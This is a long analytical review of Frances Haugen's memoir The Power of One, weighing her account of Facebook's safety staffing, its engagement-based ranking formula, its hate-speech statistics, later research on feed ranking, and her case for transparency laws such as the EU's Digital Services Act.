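# Frances Haugen's The Power of One: her account of Facebook and her case for public accountability

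## What Haugen saw at Facebook and why she disclosed it, 2019 to 2021

Frances Haugen's *The Power of One* is the memoir of a former Facebook product manager who gave about 22,000 pages of the company's internal documents to American authorities and The Wall Street Journal in 2021. Little, Brown and Company published it on 13 June 2023. The book tells how Haugen, an engineer from Iowa, came to inform on her employer, and argues that the public needs a right to see inside companies like Facebook. She called it "a policy book for people who don't like policy books" in a WBUR radio interview, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer*.

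Haugen had spent most of her career on systems that determine what people see. She joined Google after earning an engineering degree at Olin College. The work she is proudest of there allowed the search index to include single pages of books instead of whole books, which left room for material in more languages. She earned an MBA at Harvard and later managed ranking products at Yelp and Pinterest.

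When a Facebook recruiter approached Haugen in 2018, she said she would join only to work on misinformation. She cared about the problem because her friend Jonah, who had helped her recover from a long illness, began to believe conspiracy theories in 2016, including that the financier George Soros runs the world economy. She does not blame Facebook in particular for this, and told WBUR that the forums 4chan and Reddit probably had more to do with it.

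### A job Facebook could not measure

Haugen started in June 2019 in Civic Integrity, the group that dealt with elections, political misinformation and political violence. She managed its small civic misinformation team, which handled what third-party fact-checking did not cover. Facebook paid outside journalists to rate popular posts as true or false. As Haugen told WBUR, the journalists covered little beyond the most popular content in the United States and Western Europe. Most countries had no fact-checkers, and those in India might check a couple of hundred stories a month.

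Facebook judged teams by whether they moved a metric, and the obvious one for Haugen's team was the amount of false content that people saw. But Facebook counted a post as false only if a fact-checker had rated it false, and her team handled posts that no fact-checker had rated. The measured misinformation in her area was therefore zero before she began and would stay at zero whatever she did. A colleague assigned to mentor her saw this at once. According to the memoir, as quoted in Quartz's *Frances Haugen knew it was time to blow the whistle at Facebook*, the colleague told her to find a different problem because this one wasn't measurable.

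Haugen says she knew within a couple of months that she could not do the job. Besides the measurement problem, there were more ordinary reasons. TIME's late 2021 profile, *Inside Frances Haugen's Decision to Take on Facebook*, reports that everyone on the team was new to the company and that she did not have the data scientists she needed. When she told an engineering manager that this was the wrong team for the work, he told her not to be so negative. We have only her side of that exchange, and many new managers struggle to be heard at a large company. The measurement problem is harder to dismiss, because an experienced team would not have been able to solve it either.

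Facebook soon reassigned her team from work on foreign countries to the 2020 American election. One of the problems she later worked on was misinformation aimed at American police officers. A false story in such a small group can matter a good deal because of who believes it, without becoming popular enough to reach a fact-checker.

The leaked documents give a rough measure of how much Facebook's effort favoured the United States. TIME, citing the Journal's coverage, reports that Facebook spent 3.2 million hours on misinformation in 2020 and that 13 percent of that time went to content from outside the United States, although most of its users live elsewhere. That 13 percent is about 416,000 hours, or the work of about 200 people employed full time for a year. In a statement to TIME, a spokesperson said the company had dedicated teams for at-risk countries, including those without fact-checking,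 before, during and after the election, but did not dispute the 13 percent figure.

Facebook was short of staff even for the American election. Beforehand, staff drew up a grid of possible problems, covering products such as Instagram and features such as groups, hashtags and messaging. Haugen told WBUR that about 50 of the roughly 60 boxes were red, a few were yellow and none were green, and that Facebook had assigned enough people to tackle 10. A red box marked a weakness, not a harm that had already happened, and a team listing risks has some reason to mark too many boxes red. Haugen objects that managers treated the ten as a fixed limit when they could have borrowed people from ad targeting for a couple of months or skipped making another animated emoji.

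Haugen described a more telling case to the House committee that investigated the January 6th attack on the Capitol. In *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), she recalled a weekly meeting, the Civic Integrity Launch Review, that discussed a loophole in Facebook groups. When Facebook removed a group for violence, the same administrators could open another under the same name, and the new group began with a clean record. Haugen was present when the participants judged aggressive action not feasible because it would slightly slow the growth of groups. She added that Facebook might have done something about the loophole afterwards, but she knew this only from a reporter. The shortage in the case of the grid could have been bad planning, but here people explicitly weighed growth against safety and chose growth.

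### Myanmar and the neglected inbox

Haugen says she was first shocked by an example from Myanmar, where in 2017 the army drove most of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Power of One* mentions her account of how the military had set up thousands of Facebook accounts to spread inflammatory propaganda. She told WBUR that Facebook afterwards agreed to give groups such as Human Rights Watch an inbox where a specialist would answer within 24 hours. One of her first projects was to upgrade it. She found that Facebook had promised to build the inbox but not to maintain it, and it had fallen so far behind the company's other systems that it would take six months of work just to bring it up to standard.

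She saw this herself, and it is good evidence of how much priority Facebook gave such a tool when assigning engineers. It does not show whether any warning went unanswered in the meantime.

Her account of the UN's findings is less exact. She told WBUR that a UN report "very clearly" put Facebook at fault for negligence. The UN fact-finding mission's 2018 report did criticise the company, but in more guarded terms. The mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, in a country where for most users Facebook was the internet, and it judged the company's response slow and ineffective. It also asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts and messages had led to real violence, so it left open a question that Haugen treats as settled. Cadwalladr (2026), in *'We have a $1tn company acting desperate'*, attributes to the UN the stronger phrase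 that social media had played a "determining role", but this comes from a remark the mission's chairman made to reporters in March 2018, months before the report.

The death tolls also differ. According to WBUR's interviewer, the book gives figures of 25,000 deaths and 700,000 people displaced. The displacement figure agrees with the mission's, but the mission regarded an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths as conservative. The toll could therefore have been higher than 10,000, but the mission did not establish that it was.

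### The break-up of Civic Integrity

Haugen's own team had lost its original task when Facebook turned it towards the American election, and by the end of 2020 she was working on counter-espionage. Facebook then broke up the larger group, Civic Integrity. Later accounts differ on whether this happened in 2020 or 2021, but reports from the time place it in December 2020. The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* drew on internal memos sent on a Wednesday. *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a critical list by the advocacy group Accountable Tech, dates that article to Thursday 3 December 2020, so the memos went out on 2 December. Facebook dispersed the group's roughly 300 people into a bigger organisation, Central Integrity, under Guy Rosen, a vice president. Samidh Chakrabarti, the head of Civic Integrity, was on leave, and The Information expected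 him to look for another role.

Facebook denies that it dissolved the team. It told TIME that it had spread the members across the company to amplify their influence. Facebook also said that the election safeguards still needed were in place in February 2021, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Calls Devastating '60 Minutes' Whistleblower Segment 'Misleading'*. In a press report that Nieman Lab quotes, former employees said Facebook made the change because management had grown tired of the team's criticism.

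The memos support Facebook's account of where the group's members went, but they do not show why they were moved. Splitting up a group does some harm even if every member keeps a job. According to TIME, this group's leader had asked its members to take an oath to put the public good before Facebook's private interest. Accountable Tech points out that Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol five weeks after the split, but nobody has shown that the old structure would have prevented any of it.

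Haugen's contact with Jeff Horwitz, who covered Facebook for the Journal, began the same week. He had been sending hundreds of notes to current employees. Horwitz (2023) writes in his book *Broken Code* that she answered one on LinkedIn a few weeks after the 2020 election. Haugen said at a conference that she wrote to him on the day Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, according to the transcript in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022). So his message had reached her by the start of December 2020 at the latest. The memoir mentions nine months of friendship before October 2021, which would point to January, but this looks like a round number.

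### Quitting, staying or telling the public

According to Haugen, everyone who works on safety at Facebook faces the same dilemma. They learn that a problem the company neglects may kill people who do not know they are at risk. They can resign, perhaps with a memo they hope somebody will read, or they can stay because too few people are already working on the problem. Haugen decided instead to involve the public.

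Haugen's own objection to resigning is that it leaves the problem unchanged. A better objection is that other people had already quit and talked, with little effect. Before Horwitz met her, former employees had told him that Facebook's automated enforcement could not do what the company advertised and that the company knew far more about harm than it admitted. But they could offer little proof, because they had left their work behind.

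Her case against staying is weaker, at least until December 2020. She watched colleagues burn out, and according to Quartz, she writes in the memoir of "agonizing" over whether she was only window dressing. She also told WBUR that she did not have the arrogance to think one woman could solve problems of that size. These reasons suggest that staying was painful and insufficient, but not that it was useless, since the inbox needed six months of work and somebody had to be there to do it.

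The reorganisation was the deciding factor. At the 2022 conference, Haugen cited her MBA in explaining that large organisations change when their leaders choose a vanguard and protect it while the rest follow. She had thought Civic Integrity was that vanguard, and when Facebook's leaders broke it up, she stopped expecting the company to repair itself. Her inference is reasonable, but it depends on reading the move as a retreat, which Facebook disputes.

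Haugen did not first take her worries quietly to an authority because she did not know whom to call. Her father, who had run medical laboratories, raised this problem during the months she spent with her parents in the pandemic. According to Quartz, she recalled that even the lowest-level technician in his labs knew how to report malpractice, while she did not, though she was working on matters of national security.

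Haugen said in 2022 that 10 or 20 million lives were at risk over the next 20 years, mostly in poorer countries where Facebook is in practice the whole internet. She offered no calculation, so the figure is better read as a sign of how strongly she felt than as an estimate. Her sense of the stakes does explain why she could talk of accepting ten years in prison. Disclosure was also easier for her than it would have been for many colleagues, because she had parents to confide in and, as she implied to The New York Times, money from a well-timed purchase of cryptocurrency. She has since said she feels "kind of guilty" that other people model their disclosures on hers.

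### From Horwitz to the Senate

Horwitz and Haugen first met on a hiking trail in the hills behind Oakland, on the weekend after she replied. Progress was slow for some months. She had a new manager to satisfy, worried that foreign governments might be listening to her phone, and at times stopped responding to him. In March 2021 she moved to Puerto Rico, partly because warmth eases her nerve pain, and then found out that Facebook did not let employees work from an American territory. She had about a month left at the company. She copied about 22,000 pages in all, probably half of them within a couple of weeks, and left in May.

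Much of what Haugen collected was other people's work. According to TIME, she followed the careers of colleagues she admired and gathered their research and proposals. Horwitz could not properly ask her for particular documents, but he did ask questions, and he said at the 2022 conference that he had been pushing her. Haugen thanked him there for questions that helped her see what the public most needed to know. The collection is therefore a selection, made by someone who believed the company was failing and had a reporter's questions in mind. Facebook made a similar complaint after she appeared on television, calling the story told from its documents misleading. Haugen's position is a little stronger than that complaint suggests, because she gave the Journal permission to publish the documents in full, though it chose not to.

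Haugen's lawyers submitted eight complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors. The United States had no regulator for what a ranking algorithm does to its users, but a company that misleads its shareholders may break securities law, and that law protects people who report it. Kissane notes in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* that each complaint concerns one specific way the company misled investors and the public. The lawyers submitted documents with these accusations, but no tribunal had tested them. Haugen's publisher dates her disclosure to the SEC and the Journal to the spring of 2021, whereas TIME says her disclosures to the SEC and Congress began in late summer. The earlier date is probably right for the Journal and the later one for the authorities. By October, according to Morris (2021), in *How Facebook whistleblower Frances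 Haugen became the company's worst nightmare*, some of the documents had also gone to the attorneys general of five states.

Haugen had not meant to become a public figure. According to Australian Book Review, the memoir describes how she considered staying anonymous. She made the final decision to go public only in August 2021. Her lawyers had told her it was delusional to expect that Facebook would not expose her. The company could see who had opened which files, and once the Journal asked it for comment, it could name her first and choose how to describe her.

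The Journal began publishing the Facebook Files in September, about four months after she left Facebook. She had expected the wait to be a month or six weeks. She revealed her identity on the CBS programme 60 Minutes on 3 October and testified before the Senate's subcommittee on consumer protection two days later. Later that month, a group of American news organisations and another in Europe received redacted copies of the documents, and a second wave of articles followed.

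In an extract from the memoir, Haugen explains why the senators were already angry. In August, she writes, they had asked Facebook whether its research had ever found that its products could harm the mental health of children and teenagers. The company replied that it knew of no consensus on how much screen time is too much, which did not answer the question. Its researchers had found that 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. This is much narrower than saying that Instagram harms a third of girls, and Haugen allows that Instagram is probably a positive force for many children. But it was still the kind of finding the senators had asked about.

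*Whistleblower to Senate* (Goodkind, 2021) reported that Haugen called Facebook "morally bankrupt" in her testimony. She also told the senators that almost nobody outside Facebook knew what happened inside it. In the memoir, she puts more weight on how decent people came to act as they did. She writes that Facebook was full of kind and conscientious employees, but that it trusted computable numbers over human judgment, and those numbers seldom recorded the problems that employees prevented.

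### Zuckerberg's reply

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, answered in a blog post after the hearing. He said that most people at the company did not recognise the "false picture" of it. He asked why Facebook would have built an industry-leading research programme if it wanted to ignore research, and why it employed more people to fight harmful content than any other company in the field, even larger ones, if it did not care about the problem. The company told TIME that it spent $5 billion a year on safety, and Facebook's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) put its safety and security staff at more than 40,000.

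Haugen's answer, given to WBUR in 2023, was that these totals mean little unless compared with the size of the network. Facebook had about 3.1 billion users, five or six times as many as Twitter at its height, so she thought it should employ more people than anyone else. She put its profit margin at more than 20 percent, and usually more than 25, and argued that a company with tens of billions of dollars left over cannot claim to be unable to hire people to work on genocide. At the 2022 conference she called this a "chosen constraint". She added that Meta had since dismissed a large share of the researchers Zuckerberg had cited as proof of good faith.

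Haugen has the stronger argument on the narrow point. Nobody can tell from a headcount whether 40,000 people are enough, and she had described shortages in particular places: an inbox without maintenance, a team without data scientists, and 50 red boxes with staff for 10. Zuckerberg's question about research also doesn't address her charge that the company did the research and then failed to act on it. However, the profit argument proves less than she wants it to. It shows that Facebook could have paid for more people, but not how quickly it could have found Burmese speakers or how much harm they would have prevented. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how the 40,000 were divided by country, language and task, which Zuckerberg did not explain in his post.

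## Her argument that outsiders cannot check Facebook's algorithms

Haugen thinks the central problem is that the public does not know what happens inside Facebook, such as how it divides its safety staff. She considers this more important than any single harm the company may cause.

Haugen writes, in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that software differs from a physical product because the user "can see its results only on a screen". Each Facebook user also sees a different feed, so someone who comes across a cruel post cannot tell whether it reached a hundred people or ten million. Facebook has this information because it keeps the records of every feed. But its software runs in data centres that no outsider can inspect, and the company did not let academics study the data, according to the extract from the memoir.

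The public therefore depends on figures that the company chooses and defines. In a text-message interview with Matsakis, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen on what social media companies are still hiding*, Haugen gave the example of Facebook's report on its most viewed content, which ranked posts by the number of people who saw them, not by total views. A post that 1,000 people see once each would rank above one that 400 people see five times each, although the second has twice as many views. The report also covered only the United States, where she says the company spends most on safety.

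Haugen concludes that the public cannot tell a rare harm from a common one. In the memoir, she grants that Facebook was technically right to tell the senators there was no consensus on screen time, but says this was largely because the company withheld the data researchers needed to reach one. In a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *The Power of One by Frances Haugen*, she says the critical question was whether a company that hid its research should be "the one to decide when 'too many' children had been harmed", rather than whether Instagram was safe enough.

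*Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), her written testimony to the Senate, compares Facebook's regulators to a transport department that can only watch cars on the highway and never crash-test one. Her comparison with tobacco is more exact. When cigarette makers claimed that filters made smoking safer, scientists could buy filtered cigarettes and test them, but nobody could buy a copy of Facebook's ranking system to test.

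In October 2021 Haugen told a British parliamentary committee that Google and Twitter were "radically more transparent" than Facebook (transcript, Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). She said that researchers downloaded Google's search results every day and that Twitter released about a tenth of its public tweets for anyone to analyse. The Irish Times' reviewer considers Google, her former employer, even more closed than Facebook and finds it odd that she spares it. Both views are partly right, because anyone can type a query into Google and record the results, which nobody can do with a stranger's Facebook feed, but the results don't show how Google ranked them.

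### How the 2018 formula ordered posts

Haugen told WBUR that each time somebody opens Facebook, the software chooses from 100,000 or more posts. Meta says the system gathers new posts from the user's friends, pages and groups, then uses thousands of signals to predict which ones will interest that user most. Engagement-based ranking puts first the posts the user is most likely to click on, react to, comment on or share. Before 2018, according to Haugen, Facebook judged content mainly by how long it kept people on the site.

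In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced a new goal, "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the change for the Journal, using the leaked documents. Zuckerberg presented it as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it, since research suggested that passively watching videos was bad for them. According to internal memos, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and it feared that people would eventually leave.

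Facebook measured its success with points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. According to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, a comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Another report gives the same point values but disagrees with CNN's about replies to event invitations. The example below applies the formula to two invented posts, one about a library's new opening hours and one insulting people who disagree with its author.

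| Interaction | Points each | Library post | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 (100 points) | 20 (20 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 4 (20 points) | 30 (150 points) |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 (60 points) | 12 (360 points) |
| Significant reshares | 30 | 0 | 5 (150 points) |
| Total | | 106 interactions, 180 points | 67 interactions, 680 points |

The formula scores the insulting post far above the library post, even though the library post received more interactions. Facebook could also favour posts among friends by multiplying a score by 0.5 for interactions between members of the same group and by 0.3 for those between strangers. But the insulting post would still win by 204 points to 180 even if all its interactions came from strangers and all the library post's came from friends, whose interactions counted in full.

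Much of the press coverage concerned the angry-face emoji. Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, Facebook cut this to one and a half times in 2020. That cut would barely change the scores in this example, to 575 and 166, because most of the insulting post's points come from comments, and a hostile five-word comment earns as much as a kind one of the same length. The actual feed used predictions for each reader, so the example shows only the direction of the weights' effect.

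There is some evidence that publishers and politicians noticed the effects of Facebook's ranking change. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading best. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. Both had reasons to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent and a party may like to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. But Facebook's data scientists similarly wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades.

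One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", moved a post up a user's feed if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. She reported in a memo that April that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

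According to the New York Journal of Books, Haugen's memoir gives a starker account, in which Zuckerberg rejected the advice of more than 60 of his experts to turn downstream MSI off. The memo supports her on the refusal and the reason for it. However, Facebook had already reduced the boost for two important subjects and was making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In August 2021 it also announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The episode supports her point about secrecy better than her point about Zuckerberg. Until the memo leaked, the public could not have known that Facebook had a remedy, used it for some subjects and withheld it from others because it might reduce engagement.

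### Two figures for hate speech

Haugen's complaint about flattering statistics is easiest to check in the case of hate speech. Facebook looks for hate speech with classifiers, programs that estimate whether a post belongs to a forbidden category. A classifier's recall is the share of all hateful posts that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful.

Suppose that people publish 10,000 hateful posts and the classifier has a recall of 5 percent, so it catches 500 and misses 9,500. If its precision is 90 percent, it flags about 556 posts in total, and about 56 harmless posts come down as well. Suppose also that the classifier found 485 of the 500 hateful posts before any user reported them. Facebook's "proactive rate" is then 485 divided by 500, or 97 percent, although 95 percent of the hateful posts are still up.

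Facebook published a real figure of this kind in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021), which gave a proactive rate of over 97 percent, up from 23.6 percent when the company first reported it. Rosen, the vice president who had taken over the former Civic Integrity staff, acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

Haugen told the British committee that Facebook caught 3 to 5 percent of hate speech. The figure comes from a 2021 internal study, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, which estimated that Facebook "may action as little as 3-5% of hate". According to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which reprints the start of a Journal article, employees estimated that the posts removed by automated systems had generated 3 to 5 percent of all views of hate speech. The share of posts removed could be higher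 or lower, depending on how widely those posts had spread. However, another internal document, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, does refer to hate speech "posted to Facebook" and says the company was deleting less than 5 percent of it, which it calls an optimistic estimate.

Both figures can be true, but they are easy to confuse. The committee's chairman, Damian Collins, asked Haugen about Facebook's claim to remove 97 percent of the hate speech it finds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), summarising the Washington Post's reporting, described Zuckerberg's earlier figure of 94 percent in the same way. Haugen explained to Collins that the proactive rate does not measure the share of detected hate speech that Facebook removes.

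The rate can rise while enforcement gets worse. According to the Journal's documents, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. If reviewers in the example removed only 5 posts after user reports instead of 15, the proactive rate would rise from 97 to 99 percent, even though ten more hateful posts would stay up.

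Rosen's main reply was that people should look at prevalence, the share of all views that are views of hate speech. Kantor (2020) explains in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* that Facebook takes a sample of what people saw and sends it to reviewers in different languages and regions, who label the violations. Prevalence was 0.10 percent in the third quarter of 2020, and Rosen put it at 0.05 percent a year later. Prevalence is a much better measure than the proactive rate because it counts what the software missed. It also captures the effect of showing doubtful posts to fewer people without deleting them.

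Haugen told the committee that she was not sure she trusted such numbers, since Facebook was so bad at detecting hate speech. This objection is weak, because human reviewers label the sample. Her better objection was that an average can hide how concentrated hateful views are among some users. According to the memoir, the average user sees 20 or 30 posts a day, while the top 1 percent of adult users may see 2,000 or 3,000. At Rosen's rate, someone who sees 25 posts a day would see a hateful one about every 80 days, and someone who sees 2,500 would see more than one a day. If all the hateful views went to 5 percent of users with ordinary reading habits, hate speech would make up 1 percent of what they saw, 20 times the average.

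The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, had made a similar objection, as Fortune (2020) reported. It said prevalence ignored how algorithms can increase exposure to hate speech for people who already look for it, and that the 2020 rate could still mean 10 billion views a week. Facebook agreed that nobody should use the measure to draw conclusions about the average user's experience. Rosen also pointed out that outside experts had reviewed the company's metrics and that the accounting firm EY would audit them. An audit can establish that Facebook calculated its average correctly, but anyone who wants to know the rate for Amharic speakers or for the heaviest users still has to ask Facebook.

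### Whether ranking changes what people think

Haugen told the committee that Facebook was "unquestionably" making hate worse. This claim is in slight tension with her argument that outsiders cannot find out what the algorithms do, because she had read internal research that supported her but her audience could not repeat it. The two claims are also separate, since ranking could do little harm and the public could still have had no way to know.

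Independent evidence on the question came six weeks after the book, on 27 July 2023, when academics working with Meta published four papers on the 2020 American election. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes two of the experiments. In one, about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, and the researchers gave some of them a feed that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party had not changed significantly.

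The other experiment removed reshares from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users. They saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but again the researchers detected no change in polarization. These users also knew less about the news, because more of the reshared material came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Limiting reshares therefore has a drawback that Haugen seldom mentions in her case against downstream MSI. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) describes a third experiment, in which researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude.

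In the WBUR interview the next day, Haugen answered that Facebook had removed the algorithm but left people in groups that only made sense with one. When the feed was new, she said, nobody belonged to a group with a million members, because its posts would have crowded out everything else. This could matter a great deal, since she had told the British committee from memory that something like 60 percent of News Feed content came from groups. But her objection applies to the newest-first feed and hardly at all to the other two experiments. It is also a little awkward for her because she had suggested chronological feeds to improve Facebook, as Tech Policy Press notes.

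A broader objection is that changing the feeds of a few thousand people does not change what everyone else writes. If the Polish party posts more attacks because the formula rewards them, people in the experiment still see more attacks, whatever order the posts come in. Milli and colleagues (2025) make this point about the 2020 research in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In their own study of Twitter, they asked people how they felt after reading individual tweets. Readers felt warmer towards their own political side and colder towards the other after tweets picked by the engagement-based algorithm than after tweets from a chronological feed. The study did not establish whether the feelings lasted.

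In September 2024 the journal Science also published a letter by Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues disputing the conditions of the 2020 test. They argued that Facebook's emergency election measures had reduced untrustworthy news in its standard feed during part of the study. If so, the comparison group was using an unusually cautious version of the algorithm for that period. That would make the results a weaker guide to how Facebook works in an ordinary month, though the random assignment would still be valid.

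Later experiments have found small effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, summarise two experiments on X, formerly Twitter. Piccardi and colleagues moved polarizing posts down people's feeds for ten days, and those people's feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about 2.1 degrees on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues switched people between the algorithmic and chronological feeds, and found mixed effects on political opinions and none on hostility between parties.

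Stray and colleagues ran a much longer trial themselves, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five new ones, which favoured, for example, constructive posts or reliable news. Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by about 1.5 degrees, roughly the amount it has typically grown every two and a half years in the United States. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly fewer good experiences. Zuckerberg had been unwilling to lose engagement in 2020, but in this trial time on Facebook fell by only about 22 seconds a day, and time on X rose by about 19.

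These results support a modest version of Haugen's causal claim, that ranking can shift political hostility a little, at least among American users. They do not test her most serious claim, that ranking contributes to violence in countries like Myanmar and Ethiopia.

The 2020 experiments needed Meta's cooperation. The company could not censor the findings, but it could turn down a proposed study on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Stray and colleagues did not need the platforms' cooperation, because their volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged posts on their own computers and recorded 196 million items. Outsiders can therefore check more than Haugen's starkest statements suggest. But the extension did not work in phone apps, and it gave the researchers no access to what the companies had already learned from their own tests.

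## Her case for public accountability and its record since 2023

Haugen wants the law to make companies disclose what outsiders cannot find out. In the WBUR interview she named three rights, which she took from a law the European Union had passed the year before. The public should have the right to make technology companies disclose the risks of their products, to ask questions and get real answers, and to research independently what the platforms are doing.

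Some of the information she wants is simple. In a 2023 podcast with Sullivan, *The Frances Haugen interview*, she said that platforms need not let academics "root around in the raw data". They could publish every week how many children were online after 11 p.m., midnight, 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. She guaranteed that a company forced to do this would soon find ways to help children log off, though she cannot know that. The company already has these figures in its logs, and nobody has to agree first on which posts are harmful. But many children lie about their age, so the company would count only those it knew to be children.

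### Changing the design instead of removing posts

Haugen would rather change how the products work than have companies take down more posts. She told Matsakis that rewriting safety systems for smaller languages is not cost-effective, so removal leaves the most vulnerable people behind. Requiring users to open a link before resharing it works the same way in Burmese as in English. She also suggested prioritizing content people asked for over content an algorithm predicts they want.

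Haugen's memoir proposes that Meta offer to slow a child's scrolling late in the evening until the child gives up and goes to sleep, according to the New York Journal of Books. Meta could do this with code it already has for slowing the service down for hackers. Haugen told Sullivan that an app could also detect when someone was looking at more and more posts associated with eating disorders, and ask whether they wanted to continue.

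Haugen opposes making every user show a driver's licence to keep out children under 13, which she says doesn't work and threatens civil liberties. She would instead start with the obvious cases, such as a child whose Instagram profile names a fourth-grade class. A few thousand confirmed cases would be enough to train software to find the rest.

These proposals avoid many arguments about censorship, but they can have side effects. In the 2020 experiment on reshares, a design change left people knowing less about the news. Someone has to test each change, and currently only the company can do that at full scale.

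### The comparison with Ralph Nader

Haugen compares her campaign with that of Ralph Nader, the American lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the car industry in 1965. Within about a year, Congress held hearings, passed a safety law and created the Department of Transportation. Seat belts became compulsory in new cars soon afterwards. Haugen said that nearly two years after her own disclosures, Americans were still having very basic conversations about transparency.

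Her explanation is that Nader had many people behind him. She told Sullivan that the world then had easily 100,000 automotive engineers, who had known for years that seat belts would save lives. She also describes an "ecosystem of accountability". Insurers funded research at places like the University of Michigan because they might avoid paying for an accident if they could show that the car, not the driver, had caused it. The research trained graduate students whom carmakers could later hire. Lawyers looked for people injured by faulty cars and sued on their behalf.

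She says the comparison fails because almost nobody outside the platforms has the knowledge to fill these roles. No college taught a class on the trade-offs in designing a social network, and companies trained their own safety staff. She also says that only the platforms can do causal studies, but the browser-extension trial of 2024 and 2025 showed that this is an overstatement. The financial incentives also differ, because insurers had a direct interest in safer cars and no industry has an equally clear interest in whether teenagers sleep badly. The closest equivalents to insurers are schools and state governments, which pay for some of the damage and have become major plaintiffs against Meta.

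Haugen founded a non-profit, Beyond the Screen, in 2022 to build such an ecosystem. Its plans included training lawyers for class actions and advising pension funds on selling their shares in technology companies. She also wanted a simulated social network on which students could try out different rules, as they do experiments in chemistry class. In its "standard of care" project, fellows at Duke and Georgetown universities were to document harms to children and list general ways to reduce them. Technologists would then add specific methods, and lawyers could ask a court to order a company to use them and to prove with data that it had.

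Haugen has since appealed to advertisers. At a forum in Barcelona in 2026, she asked brands to put 10 percent of their advertising budgets into platforms that meet transparency standards, according to Mobile World Capital's *When platforms had to choose between safety and profits, they chose profits*. Those platforms would regularly survey their users, especially minors, about addiction, sleep, school performance and unwanted content, and publish the results. The record of advertiser pressure is discouraging, since more than a thousand companies joined a boycott of Facebook in July 2020 and its revenue still grew that quarter. But her proposal asks less of brands than a boycott, because they could shift a tenth of their budgets without leaving Facebook.

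### What regulation has delivered

Haugen admires the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year how they might spread illegal content, harm minors or damage elections. They must reduce the risks they find and submit to an independent audit. The European Commission can demand information from them and fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, the limit would be about $12 billion.

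The DSA requires platforms to let eligible researchers use public data, such as posts on open pages. Researchers who want internal data apply to a national regulator, which vets the project and sends the request to the company. That route opened only in October 2025, almost three years after the law came into force.

In 2023 Haugen told Matsakis that the DSA would be "transformative" because the public would have the right to ask questions and get answers. This overstates the law, which gives that right only to regulators and to approved researchers, whose research must concern risks in the EU. She was more careful when she told Sullivan that the data would probably not show how things work in the United States.

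Enforcement on data access has been slow. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow popular posts. The Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. A preliminary finding carries no penalty, and the companies can reply before the Commission decides. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Haugen said in June 2026 that regulators and others had not fully used the DSA's powers. Giuliano da Empoli, a political writer who also spoke at the Barcelona forum, blamed fear and geopolitics for the failure to apply existing laws.

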